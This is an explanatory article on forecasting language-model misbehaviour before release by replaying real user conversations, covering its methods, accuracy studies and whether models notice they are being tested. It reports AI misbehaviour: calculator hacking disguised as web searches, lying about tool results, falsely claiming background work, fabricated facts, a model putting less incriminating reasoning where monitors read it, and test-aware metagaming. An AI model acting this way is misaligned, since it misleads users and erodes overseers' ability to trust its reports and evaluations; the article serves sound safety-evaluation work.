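# Building safety evaluations from real deployment traffic

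## How real conversations become a safety test

AI developers test a new language model before release to learn how it may misbehave, such as by helping with harmful requests, making things up, or misleading users. For most of these tests, people write the prompts or pick ones that seem likely to provoke a failure. In a newer approach, the developer gives the new model conversations that real users had with an earlier model, and uses its answers to predict how it will behave after release. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

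A developer deploys a model when it releases the model for real work, either to the public or to the company's own engineers. Deployment traffic is the conversations and agent tasks that these users carry out with the model. The product stores a log of each conversation, which records what the user typed and what the model replied. If the model works as an agent that operates software, the log also records the commands it ran and their results. The candidate model is the new model awaiting release.

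A safety evaluation gives a model a set of inputs and counts the replies that break some rule. The grader who identifies those replies can be a person, but for hundreds of thousands of replies it is usually another language model, given a written description of one kind of misbehaviour, such as harassment. The count divided by the number of replies is the prevalence of that misbehaviour. Prevalence can also be measured as a share of conversations, users or views. A harm that appears in one reply out of 10,000 may appear in a larger share of conversations, since a conversation can contain many replies.

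Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, distinguish two purposes of safety evaluations. One is to see how a model behaves under stress, in situations that almost never arise. The other is to learn what goes wrong in ordinary use, and how often. Prompts chosen for their difficulty suit stress testing, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often problems occur, because they have no known relation to the millions of other prompts that users send.

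### Four uses of deployment traffic

Developers use traffic for several purposes, which are easy to confuse because in each of them a grader reads real conversations.

In monitoring, the developer samples a released model's conversations, grades the replies it gave and tracks the rates of misbehaviour over time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, point out that developers can do this internally but outside evaluators generally cannot, because the conversations are private. Monitoring can also catch individual cases as they happen. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the company runs a misalignment monitor over all outside use of Astra that involves tools. It based this monitor on an internal system that pages staff who can stop a task. Monitoring measures how often a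 misbehaviour occurs in real use, as accurately as the grader allows, but only after users have encountered it.

A hard-case set consists of real conversations that earlier models handled badly, which the developer uses to test each new model. OpenAI calls its main set Production Benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, failed 21% of the harassment cases in the hard set. In ordinary traffic, graders flagged harassment in about 63 of every 100,000 of its replies, or 0.06%. The rates differ because the hard set contains little except the kind of conversation in which models fail. Such sets are useful for checking whether a new model does better where its predecessors failed. OpenAI has another set made of conversations in which users flagged a factual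 error, and it checks both whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Developers also need a way to find good cases in a large log. LASER, a tool that appears in OpenAI's *Research and Releases*, combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating.

A replay evaluation draws conversations at random, regardless of how the earlier model did, and has the candidate model write a new reply to each. Because the sample is uniform, the share of bad replies can be used directly to forecast how common they will be after release. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation.

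Developers can also search logs for failures that nobody has thought to look for. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had reasoning models find conversations in which the user's mood worsened and determine whether the assistant had caused it. Such conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked in ambiguous terms for an Excel macro, the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user came back to report that all the data was gone. A grader shown only the assistant's reply would have found little wrong with it. In another case, the assistant ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to do more, which was irritating only because it was repeated. The models then group the cases they find into themes.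 This kind of search can find new types of failure, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because it starts with unhappy users and can miss errors that users don't notice.

In practice, each use of real conversations can build on the one before. A team might search them and find a failure, write a grader for it, replay conversations with the next model to estimate how often that model will fail the same way, and later check the estimate through monitoring.

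### Red teaming, live experiments and simulated users

Red teaming also aims to show how a model will behave in the world. People or attacker models try to make the candidate model fail. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but doesn't show how many users will encounter it. Replay measures ordinary failures well but will probably miss one that occurs once in ten million conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents replay as a complement to red teaming.

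An A/B test randomly assigns live users to two versions of a product and compares the results. In a staged rollout, the developer gives a model to a small group and widens access if nothing goes badly wrong. OpenAI did this internally with GPT-6 Astra, restricting its deployment for a period before letting more staff use it as a coding agent. Unlike a replay, both methods capture how people respond to the new model. However, they also expose real people to its bad replies, which users never see in a replay.

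A developer can also have a second model play the user. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra this way in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and graders checked every assistant message, not only the last. Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, generates synthetic multi-turn conversations to probe for high-stakes misconduct. The advantage over replay is that the conversation can develop in response to the candidate. But the whole conversation is invented, whereas a replay starts with a user's side that a person wrote, and a model may recognise an invented conversation as a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) tries to address this by generating several versions of the simulated user's next move and keeping the one that a preference model scores as most like real deployment data.

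### The replay procedure

Williams and colleagues set out the procedure in five steps. Call the model already in use Y and the candidate X.

Step 1 is to sample prefixes. A prefix is a real conversation cut off just after a user message. The developer takes recent traffic from Y, in the product whose future it wants to forecast, after software has removed account links and identifying details. It then picks user messages uniformly at random and deletes everything after each one. Williams and colleagues exclude some traffic, such as business accounts and users who have not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They still had about 1.3 million conversations, from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026.

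If a developer samples individual messages, longer conversations get more weight, because a conversation with twenty user messages has twenty chances of entering the sample. For the GPT-5.6 forecasts, OpenAI instead sampled uniformly among conversations and replaced the last reply in each, so a long conversation had the same weight as a short one.

In step 2, the developer feeds each prefix to the candidate, X, in a setting as close as possible to the real product, and X writes the next reply. The conversation stops there. Williams and colleagues tried simulating further turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

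This step is harder for agent tasks because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which depends on files, servers and web pages that have changed since the original run. Developers often can't rebuild all of that, and an untested model with access to live systems could do the damage they want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore use a tool simulator, another language model that produces plausible tool results. It can consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only network services. If X repeats a command from the original run, the simulator can return the original result, even if that was a failed connection. This helps less when X approaches the task very differently. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with a tool simulator to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor.

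In step 3, an automated pipeline audits the fresh replies for new kinds of misbehaviour that no existing grader covers. Its one known success is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later established that the audit would have found this before release, but they concede that one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity.

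The developer adds any new failure to the list of categories, then freezes the graders in step 4 so that the instructions for each category stay fixed. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or assistance with violent crime, and most of the other nine are ways of misleading the user. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the final reply. For the misalignment categories, it also read the candidate's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, because an honest mistake and a lie can look identical in the reply. If the grader flags K replies out of N, the simplest estimate of the rate is K/N. The researchers use (K + ½)/(N + 1) instead, so that the forecast for a category with no flags isn't exactly zero.

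In step 5, after release, the developer runs the same graders over X's replies to real users. For GPT-5.4, these replies came from the second and third weeks after launch. The developer then checks whether the list missed any important failure, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the measured ones. This check works only if the grader and software stay the same, because changing either can shift the measured rate even when the model behaves as forecast. For example, OpenAI changed its simulation pipeline so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly compare its published GPT-5.5 forecasts with GPT-5.5's behavior after release.

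The researchers have a compact notation for all this. X→Y stands for the replay in which X answers prefixes from Y's traffic, so the arrow runs from the model that writes the replies to the model that supplied the conversations. For a given misbehaviour, r(X→Y) is its prevalence in that replay, and r(X) is its prevalence in X's own traffic once X is in use. A forecast then amounts to the claim that

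r(X→Y) ≈ r(X)

with a separate claim for each category. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI put the harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, at about 8.6 per 100,000 turns. That number is r(GPT-5.6 Sol→GPT-5.5).

Apart from chance, r(X→Y) and r(X) can differ because the simulation is unfaithful or because users have started sending different things. Replaying X on its own traffic separates these causes. The replay X→X has the right prefixes, so a gap between r(X→X) and r(X) points to the simulation, perhaps to a tool that behaves differently there. A gap between r(X→Y) and r(X→X) points to the difference in prefixes. Both comparisons require traffic from X, so before release OpenAI compares r(X→Y) with r(Y→Y) to judge whether the new model is better or worse than the old. Both rates come from simulations, so flaws common to both should largely cancel.

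### One conversation from message to count

Suppose a user pastes three quotes for a new boiler into a chat with model Y and asks which will cost least over ten years. Y replies with a table. The user then asks Y to find out whether the second firm is still trading and report back later. Y explains that it cannot work in the background and offers to search now. The user thanks it and leaves.

Some weeks later, after software has removed the account link and the names and phone numbers in the quotes, the random draw selects the user's second message. The prefix consists of the quotes, the first question, Y's table and the request to report back. It leaves out Y's honest answer and the user's thanks. Candidate X receives the prefix and replies that it is looking into the matter and will have an answer within the hour. This is false, because nothing runs after the reply ends.

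The grader now checks X's reply against each of the 20 categories. The reply fits only "claims background work", so it adds one to that category's count, K. If eleven other replies in a sample of 100,000 do the same, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. The real forecast for GPT-5.4 in this category was close to that, at 12.1 per 100,000, and the rate in live traffic afterwards was 8.3.

A hard-case set would not have included this conversation, since Y handled it well. The replay ends before a live user would have come back, an hour later, to ask for the answer, so it doesn't show whether X would have owned up or invented a progress report.

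### Where the method came from

Before ChatGPT existed, social media companies estimated how common hateful or violent posts were by having reviewers label random samples of what users viewed. Williams and colleagues also cite 2013 work on computational advertising, in which Léon Bottou and colleagues treated changes to a live learning system as counterfactual interventions, asking what would have happened under a different system. Language model researchers were able to use public chat logs, notably WildChat, a million conversations that consenting users had with ChatGPT models between April 2023 and May 2024. Sheahan and Carroll recount that several groups built benchmarks from WildChat by selecting difficult prompts. For its GPT-4.5 tests, OpenAI took the 200 WildChat conversations in each category of harm whose last user message scored highest on an automatic moderation filter. OpenAI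 then built Production Benchmarks from cases in its own traffic that its models had not handled well, and later added similar sets on mental health and emotional reliance. All of these test sets favour difficult conversations. OpenAI researchers published an early post on production evaluations in December 2025, the company included experimental replay forecasts in the system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and the full account of Deployment Simulation followed in June 2026. A month later, OpenAI reported both hard-case scores and replay forecasts for GPT-5.6, side by side.

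## What a representative sample adds, and how well it forecasts

OpenAI treats its replay forecasts, but not its hard-case scores, as estimates of what happens in ordinary use. Its July 2026 system card calls even the hard-case set "representative of challenging examples from production data", so readers can't tell from the word "representative" alone whether a result estimates ordinary use. A forecast is clear only if the developer states which product, period and unit it covers.

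### Representative of what

The main study of replay, by Williams and colleagues, used ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking models of the GPT-5 series, which reason before they answer. The researchers excluded Temporary Chats, staff accounts, the business version and conversations with attached files. They also excluded all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and from the API, which other companies use to build their own products. A firm that runs a tutoring app on the same model can't use these forecasts to estimate its own risk, because its users send different messages. Similarly, when OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that result describes the work of OpenAI's own staff, and customers may use the model quite differently.

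The dates of the traffic matter because people use ChatGPT for different things in December and in March. For GPT-5.4, the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5.2 between 11 December 2025 and 31 January 2026. Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with live traffic from 12 to 26 March, which began about six weeks after the last prefix. The results therefore don't show how the model behaved in its first week or in the summer. That could matter a good deal, because in a typical category the rate varied more from week to week for a single model than it did between one model and the next.

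The study gives rates per 100,000 assistant replies, and each flagged reply counts once, however serious it is. A harassment rate of 60 per 100,000 could mean 60 mild insults or 60 threats, and they could have gone to 60 people or to one person who had asked for them.

### The argument for replay

The case for replay rests on four premises:

1. Whether a model misbehaves depends on the conversation it is in.
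2. The conversations people had with the last model resemble those they will have with the next.
3. The grader recognises the misbehaviour when it occurs.
4. The sample is large enough to contain the misbehaviour several times over.

If all four hold, the share of bad replies in the replay should be close to the share after release.

Williams and colleagues came close to measuring how much context matters. For three models, they kept the same candidate and graders but replaced recent ChatGPT prefixes with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average multiplicative error rose from 1.75x to 2.44x. Recent, representative prefixes therefore help, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain is smaller than one might expect, given that the WildChat users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors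 in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, which hardly appears in WildChat.

The second premise, that past conversations resemble future ones, is easiest to accept when a developer puts a slightly better model into the same product. For GPT-5.4, swapping old prefixes for new ones changed each category's simulated rate by at most about 2.5x. A harder test would be a model that people use for entirely new purposes, but the GPT-5 series didn't include one.

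The same grader labels the replay and the live traffic, so a grader that misses half of all lies will probably miss about half in both. The forecast will then look accurate even though the true rate is twice the forecast. Agreement between forecast and outcome therefore shows that the measurement is stable, but not that it is right. The chain of thought may also be becoming less useful to graders. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

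The rarer a failure is, the larger the sample needed to measure it. In a sample of 200,000 replies, a failure with a true rate of 5 per 100,000 will appear about ten times, and chance alone will commonly move that count by a third. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000.

Replaying real conversations can reveal failures that nobody thought of in advance, whereas handwritten prompts test only for what their writers imagined. Coverage then depends on how many conversations the developer can replay and how well it audits the results. The argument also assumes that the replay faithfully reproduces the live product, including its software and tools. The largest errors in the GPT-5 study came from differences between the two.

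### Three launches, sixty forecasts

Williams and colleagues tested the method on the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast rates for 20 categories at each launch, which gave 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. The study used roughly 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the live rates, but worked out the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

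Across the 60 pairs, forecast and outcome had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where being off by a factor of two counts the same for a rare failure as for a common one. The median error was a factor of 1.5, which for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7.

These numbers are good, but the wide range of rates makes them look more impressive than they are. The rates run from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000, so any method that can tell common failures from rare ones will score a high correlation. Based on the published figures for GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts for its 20 categories have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the live rates. Using GPT-5.2's live rates as the forecast gives a correlation of about 0.87, and the median error is again about 1.5x.

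A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know what will get worse, so the direction of change is a more useful test. The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's hard-case prompts, which exist for nine categories of disallowed content. They focused on the 13 cases where the live rate changed by at least 1.5x from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard-case prompts did so in 7. Across all 20 categories, including those with no hard-case prompts, replay predicted the direction correctly for 84% of the large changes.

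Replay predicted the wrong direction for only one large change, sexual content in GPT-5.2. The live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000, while both replay and the hard-case prompts predicted a fall. Three of the hard-case prompts' six misses were in extremism. No model had failed a hard case in that category, so the scores tied at zero, and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. That seems fair, since a test that no model fails can't predict changes. But it means that part of replay's lead comes from one test that was too easy to distinguish the models. Without extremism, replay was right on 9 of 10 changes and the hard-case prompts on 7 of 10.

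For the 14 smaller changes in these nine categories, replay predicted the direction correctly in 8 and the hard-case prompts in 9, about as well as random guessing. Small changes matter less, and some are due to chance. But a developer only learns after release which changes were large, so 12 out of 13 overstates how much it could have trusted any one forecast beforehand.

### The preregistered test

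Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, filing their predictions and method of analysis with a public registry before they saw the outcomes. Their two main hypotheses were that replay would forecast more accurately than the assumption that nothing changes, and more accurately than estimates based on the hard-case prompts.

To compare forecasts, they needed a scoring rule. Suppose the forecast rate is p, and graders later flag K out of N live replies. The score is

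loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

This measures how improbable the forecast made the actual result. A lower loss is better, and on average a forecaster does best by stating the true rate. The loss is very high when the forecast is close to zero but the misbehaviour turns out to be common, which is suitable because a developer would rather have a false alarm than a missed problem.

The table shows three of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column is the loss from the replay forecast minus the loss from assuming no change, summed over 100,000 replies, so a negative number means the replay forecast had the lower loss.

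| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, replay forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +100 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57 |
| Sum over all 20 categories | | | | +65 |

Replay performed best on "lying about tools", where the model misstates what a tool returned or invents a result. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the replay forecast came within about 4% of the new rate.

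"Fabricated facts" means that the model presents something as true even though its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this less than half as often as GPT-5.2, but it actually did so about a fifth more often.

The two results almost cancel out. The penalty grows with how common the misbehaviour is, so a few frequent categories largely determine the total. Extremism, where replay also did better, changes the total by about one point.

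In 11 of 20 categories, replay forecast GPT-5.4's rates with a lower loss than a baseline that assumed no change, but its average loss was slightly higher. To check whether this could be chance, the researchers tried every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the 20 differences in loss. About 66% of the combinations were at least as favourable to replay as the real data (p = 0.66). The study therefore doesn't support the claim that replay forecast better than the baseline, nor does it show that replay was worse.

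Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to the launch itself, because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories. They also think their simulation has a fairly constant bias, which distorts forecasts most where little has changed. In 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5x, replay had a smaller multiplicative error than the assumption of no change. It did so in only 3 of the other 9. This fits their explanation, but the split favors replay because it groups together all the categories where assuming no change was bound to be inaccurate.

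A better argument for replay is that assuming no change gives the same forecast for a safe model and a dangerous one, so it can never provide a warning. A method that is no more accurate on average may still be worth running if it sometimes catches a tripling in the rate of a problem before release, as replay did with lying about tools. But its warnings have to be reliable enough to act on, and its forecast for fabricated facts, one of the most common categories, was falsely reassuring.

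Replay forecast live rates better than the hard-case prompts did, with a lower loss in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). To convert GPT-5.4's hard-case scores into rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the hard-case scores and live rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Three points are very few for fitting a line. For example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard cases on non-violent wrongdoing, and the conversion gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000. Replay forecast 12.0, and the live rate was 11.4. Nearly all of replay's advantage comes from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism. For harassment, the hard-case estimate was closer to the live rate.

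Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The live traffic they planned to use already existed by then, but they report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. After looking, they found that an error in the code for the hard-case estimates had made that rival method look weaker than it was. They also found that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the assumption of no change look worse.

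| Version of the analysis | Replay against no change | Replay against hard-case estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64, better in 11 of 20 | p = 0.13, better in 7 of 9 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20, better in 12 of 20 | p = 0.006, better in 8 of 9 |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | p = 0.66, better in 11 of 20 | p = 0.047, better in 6 of 9 |

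Both corrections weakened the case for the researchers' own method, and to their credit they published every stage. They also say that the final result against the hard-case prompts should not count as confirmatory, although its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Nine categories give only 512 combinations of signs, and the corrections raised the number of those at least as favourable as the real data from 3 to 24. The forecasts that existed when GPT-5.4 was released, the ones a launch decision could have used, did not beat either rival by a convincing margin.

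A third hypothesis was that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's live traffic at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 conversations or more. The researchers' audit found none. A failure at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is about one in 200. The conclusion also depends on the audit noticing every new failure that appears at least ten times, an assumption the researchers could support with only one known case.

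OpenAI has since rebuilt the simulation. In July 2026, it replayed GPT-5.5 on the model's own traffic and found a median error of 1.2x, mostly within what chance would produce. This tested only the simulation. In the same system card, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 on average, but 40% more disallowed sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. OpenAI identified these two changes with a statistical test that also flags about one in ten categories where nothing has changed, so one of them could easily be noise.

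### Calculator hacking

The only known case was calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 did sums and presented them as web searches. It shows both what replay can do and how badly it can fail.

OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns a habit that earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted. No hard-case set could have caught it, since no earlier model had failed in this way, and a test writer would be unlikely to imagine it. Yet it was common in GPT-5.1, where it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour among the forecasts and outcomes that OpenAI plotted for the GPT-5 series. An audit of replayed conversations before the launch would have caught it.

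Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.1 reply to WildChat conversations, which date from long before the model existed. It showed the problematic habit about as often as it did in live traffic. Ordinary requests were enough to bring the habit out, so the old conversations didn't need to contain any trace of it.

GPT-5.4's live rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the replay forecast of 1.7 and the largest error for that model. The forecast had implied a sharp drop from GPT-5.2's live rate of 11.0, but the rate rose. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay and the live product. They suspect the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's and which they have since changed. It is plausible that this category would be affected most, because the misbehaviour consists entirely of how a model uses a tool, and a small difference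 in the tool could keep it from arising.

The two episodes involve different tasks. An audit can discover a new failure if it turns up often enough for someone to notice. Forecasting the failure's rate also requires the replay to provoke it at the same rate as the live product. A simulation with somewhat unrealistic tools may therefore still be good enough for discovery. In forecasting, an occasional error of this size casts doubt on the results for other categories too, because a developer can't tell whether an alarming or reassuring number comes from the model or the simulation. Williams and colleagues accept that such errors limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

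### Mental health

All of this evidence comes from one company comparing its own tests with its own traffic. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) also examines how built tests relate to real use, by studying Ash, Slingshot AI's chatbot for psychological support. This research also comes from people close to the product, since four of the six authors work for Slingshot and a fifth received research funding from it.

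The researchers first ran Ash and six general-purpose models, including three from the GPT-5 series, through four published safety tests. Every model scored close to 100% on two of the tests, so these no longer separated the models. One consisted of plainly unsafe requests, and the other of attempts to talk the model into giving information about suicide or self-harm over several turns. A third test used 30 prompts on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ash gave a harmful answer 6.2% of the time, and the other models between 17% and 52%. The fourth measured how directly the models answered questions about suicide, which the researchers describe as more a matter of style than of safety.

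They then drew 20,000 real conversations with Ash at random, half from September 2025 and half from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. They looked for conversations in which a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury and Ash failed to offer any crisis resources, such as a helpline number. A language model judged each conversation four times. In the September batch, one positive judgement was enough to flag a conversation. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so for December the researchers required three of the four judgements to be positive.

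The judge flagged 800 conversations. In 456 of them, Ash's separate safety classifier had already detected the risk, which triggers a banner with crisis resources. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of these, but in the other three, all about self-injury, neither the chatbot nor the banner had offered any.

The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800, but many of the 800 were false alarms. Of the 80 confirmed cases that got past the classifier, the chatbot missed 3, or nearly 4%. The first figure is relevant to the whole pipeline, and the second to the chatbot as a last line of defence.

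The judge may have overlooked some cases, so clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the full 20,000, without seeing the automatic labels. Six contained a real risk, and Ash had offered help in all six. The reported upper bound on failures is therefore about 0.5% of all conversations. That bound is correct, but it doesn't tightly limit the failure rate among people at risk, who appeared in only 1% of the conversations. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54% among such users. A representative sample reflects ordinary use, so it contains few of the conversations that matter most here.

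The audit's failure rate was much lower than the 6.2% in the prompt test, but this doesn't show that built tests exaggerate the danger. The prompt test measured harmful content from the Ash model alone, without its classifier or banner, while the audit looked for missing crisis resources in the complete product.

The better evidence is what users actually wrote. One user had devised a private code of shapes, symbols and colours for thoughts of self-harm and how urgent they were. When the user later sent messages only in this code, the safety classifier didn't flag them because nothing in them mentioned self-harm, but the chatbot remembered what the symbols meant and offered crisis resources. No published test in the study contained anything like this, and someone writing 30 prompts would probably not have thought of it.

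### Security and privacy questions

A study from a less sensitive field shows more systematically what test writers leave out. Before 2026, researchers tested language models on digital security with questions written by experts, mainly common misconceptions and frequently asked questions. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the questions people actually ask. They used three language models to search 1.7 million user messages from an enlarged version of WildChat, and found 14,727 about security or privacy. They sorted these into nine subjects and read 50 from each.

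A third of the 450 messages asked for general knowledge, much like the questions on an expert's list. Many others had no counterpart in the earlier tests, such as requests for help appealing an account ban, questions about whether a particular shopping app or website was safe, and requests for a reply to a scam email that would waste the scammer's time. About one in ten asked about the model itself, including some from people who tried to obtain its access keys. Around 7% asked for help with an attack or with getting around a restriction, and some of these presented the request as professional or educational.

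These percentages don't show how common each kind of request is, because the researchers read 50 messages from every subject, so a rare subject counts as much as a popular one. That is a sensible way to discover the range of what people ask, but replay depends on a sample that reflects how often they ask it. The researchers had also removed conversations flagged as toxic and messages with known jailbreak openings, so hostile requests are probably more common in the original data than in their sample.

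They then tested five models on 270 requests for advice, collecting ten answers from each model to each request. GPT-5.5's answers were good on average for 98% of the requests, and those of Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, for 47%. Some of the failures involved informal wording. Llama 4 took "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, for the antibiotic doxycycline. Kim and colleagues' study shows that the older expert-written questions miss much of what people ask. It doesn't show that those questions give a misleading score, because it didn't test the same models on them.

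In one study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest marks when grading, so the researchers averaged the scores of three graders. In OpenAI's study, a single OpenAI model graded other OpenAI models. A similar preference there wouldn't make the forecast differ from the live rate, since the same grader produced both, but it could make both too low.

They also found that a model can contradict itself from one run to the next. Asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, makes a site safe, Claude Opus 4.7 answered in one run that it guarantees two things and insisted in another that it guarantees only one. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10. A replay usually samples one reply per prefix, which is enough to estimate a rate over many thousands of conversations, but not to judge reliably whether the candidate model would handle any particular conversation well.

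## Whether a model can tell a replay from live use

A replay forecast is useful only if the candidate model behaves in the replay as it would with a live user. It may behave differently if it realises that nobody is waiting for its answer. OpenAI reports that current models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. One of the main arguments for replay is that real conversations should give a model little reason to suspect a test.

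### How recognition distorts a result

A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in live use. It may also behave worse, for example by deleting files carelessly because it assumes they aren't real. OpenAI mentions both possibilities in the GPT-6 Astra system card and suggests that if a model reasons about its grading during a test, developers can treat the result much like one from a contaminated test, whose questions the model saw in training.

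How much harm recognition does depends partly on how often it happens. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the replays, behaves perfectly in all of them, and misbehaves in the rest at its normal rate q. The measured rate is then

(1 − a) × q

The forecast can still be useful if the model recognises some of the replays. If it recognises 5% of them, the forecast is only 5% too low, which is small compared with the typical ChatGPT forecast error of 1.5x. If it recognises 99%, the forecast is too low by a factor of 100.

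But this calculation assumes that the recognised conversations are otherwise typical. That is doubtful, because a model may become suspicious when it finds an unusual opportunity to misbehave, such as a password in an open file. If most of the potential misbehaviour lies in the 5% of replays that the model recognises, the evaluation could miss most of it.

In a chat without tools, the model has few clues that it is in a replay, because the user's messages are real and reach it in almost the same form as in the live product. Some clues could remain, since another model wrote the earlier replies, perhaps in a noticeably different style, and the user may mention news that is months old. If the model can't tell replays from live use, it can't behave well only in replays. At most, it could misbehave only when it sees something that no replay could contain, such as an event from after its launch.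 Replay couldn't detect this failure, though it would be an elaborate one.

### Three measures of awareness

Williams and colleagues used three measures to look for signs of awareness in GPT-5.2's live ChatGPT conversations, in replays where GPT-5.2 answered prefixes from its own traffic, and in a collection of traditional tests.

Evaluation detection measures whether the model can recognise a test when asked. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the whole conversation afterwards and classifies it as real use or a test. The model that wrote the replies may never have considered whether it was being tested.

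Verbalised awareness measures whether the model mentions being evaluated without being asked. A monitor, also GPT-5.2, checks the chain of thought for explicit reasoning that the interaction is an alignment evaluation.

Metagaming is a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The model can do this without calling the situation a test, for example by reasoning about which hidden checks its program must pass.

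The table shows the share of conversations or test runs in which each sign appeared. The scheming tests look for covert misconduct such as sabotage, and the reward-hacking tests include coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly. The capability tests are four sets of mathematics, coding and other technical problems.

| Measure | Live traffic | Replay | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests | Capability tests |
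|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Verbalised awareness | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.84% to 29.1% |

By all three measures, the replays looked no more like tests than live traffic did. The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The live conversations it mistook for tests came largely from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. About 5% of ordinary use resembles a test, so replays of that use include such conversations too.

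The close match in detection rates is only limited evidence that a model can't tell a replay from live use. A replay differs from the original conversation only in its last reply, so a detector that judges mainly by the user's request would almost certainly give similar results for both. The detector also had to distinguish real use from tests in general, which is easier to get wrong than judging whether the last reply came from a replay. A model that knew how replays work could look for more specific clues.

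Another limitation is that GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas in a real forecast a different model wrote the earlier replies. The GPT-5.4 forecasts, which included verbalised awareness as one of the 20 categories, offer some reassurance. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, graders flagged verbalised awareness 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in live use. Reading its predecessor's replies doesn't seem to have made GPT-5.4 much more likely to write that it was in a test.

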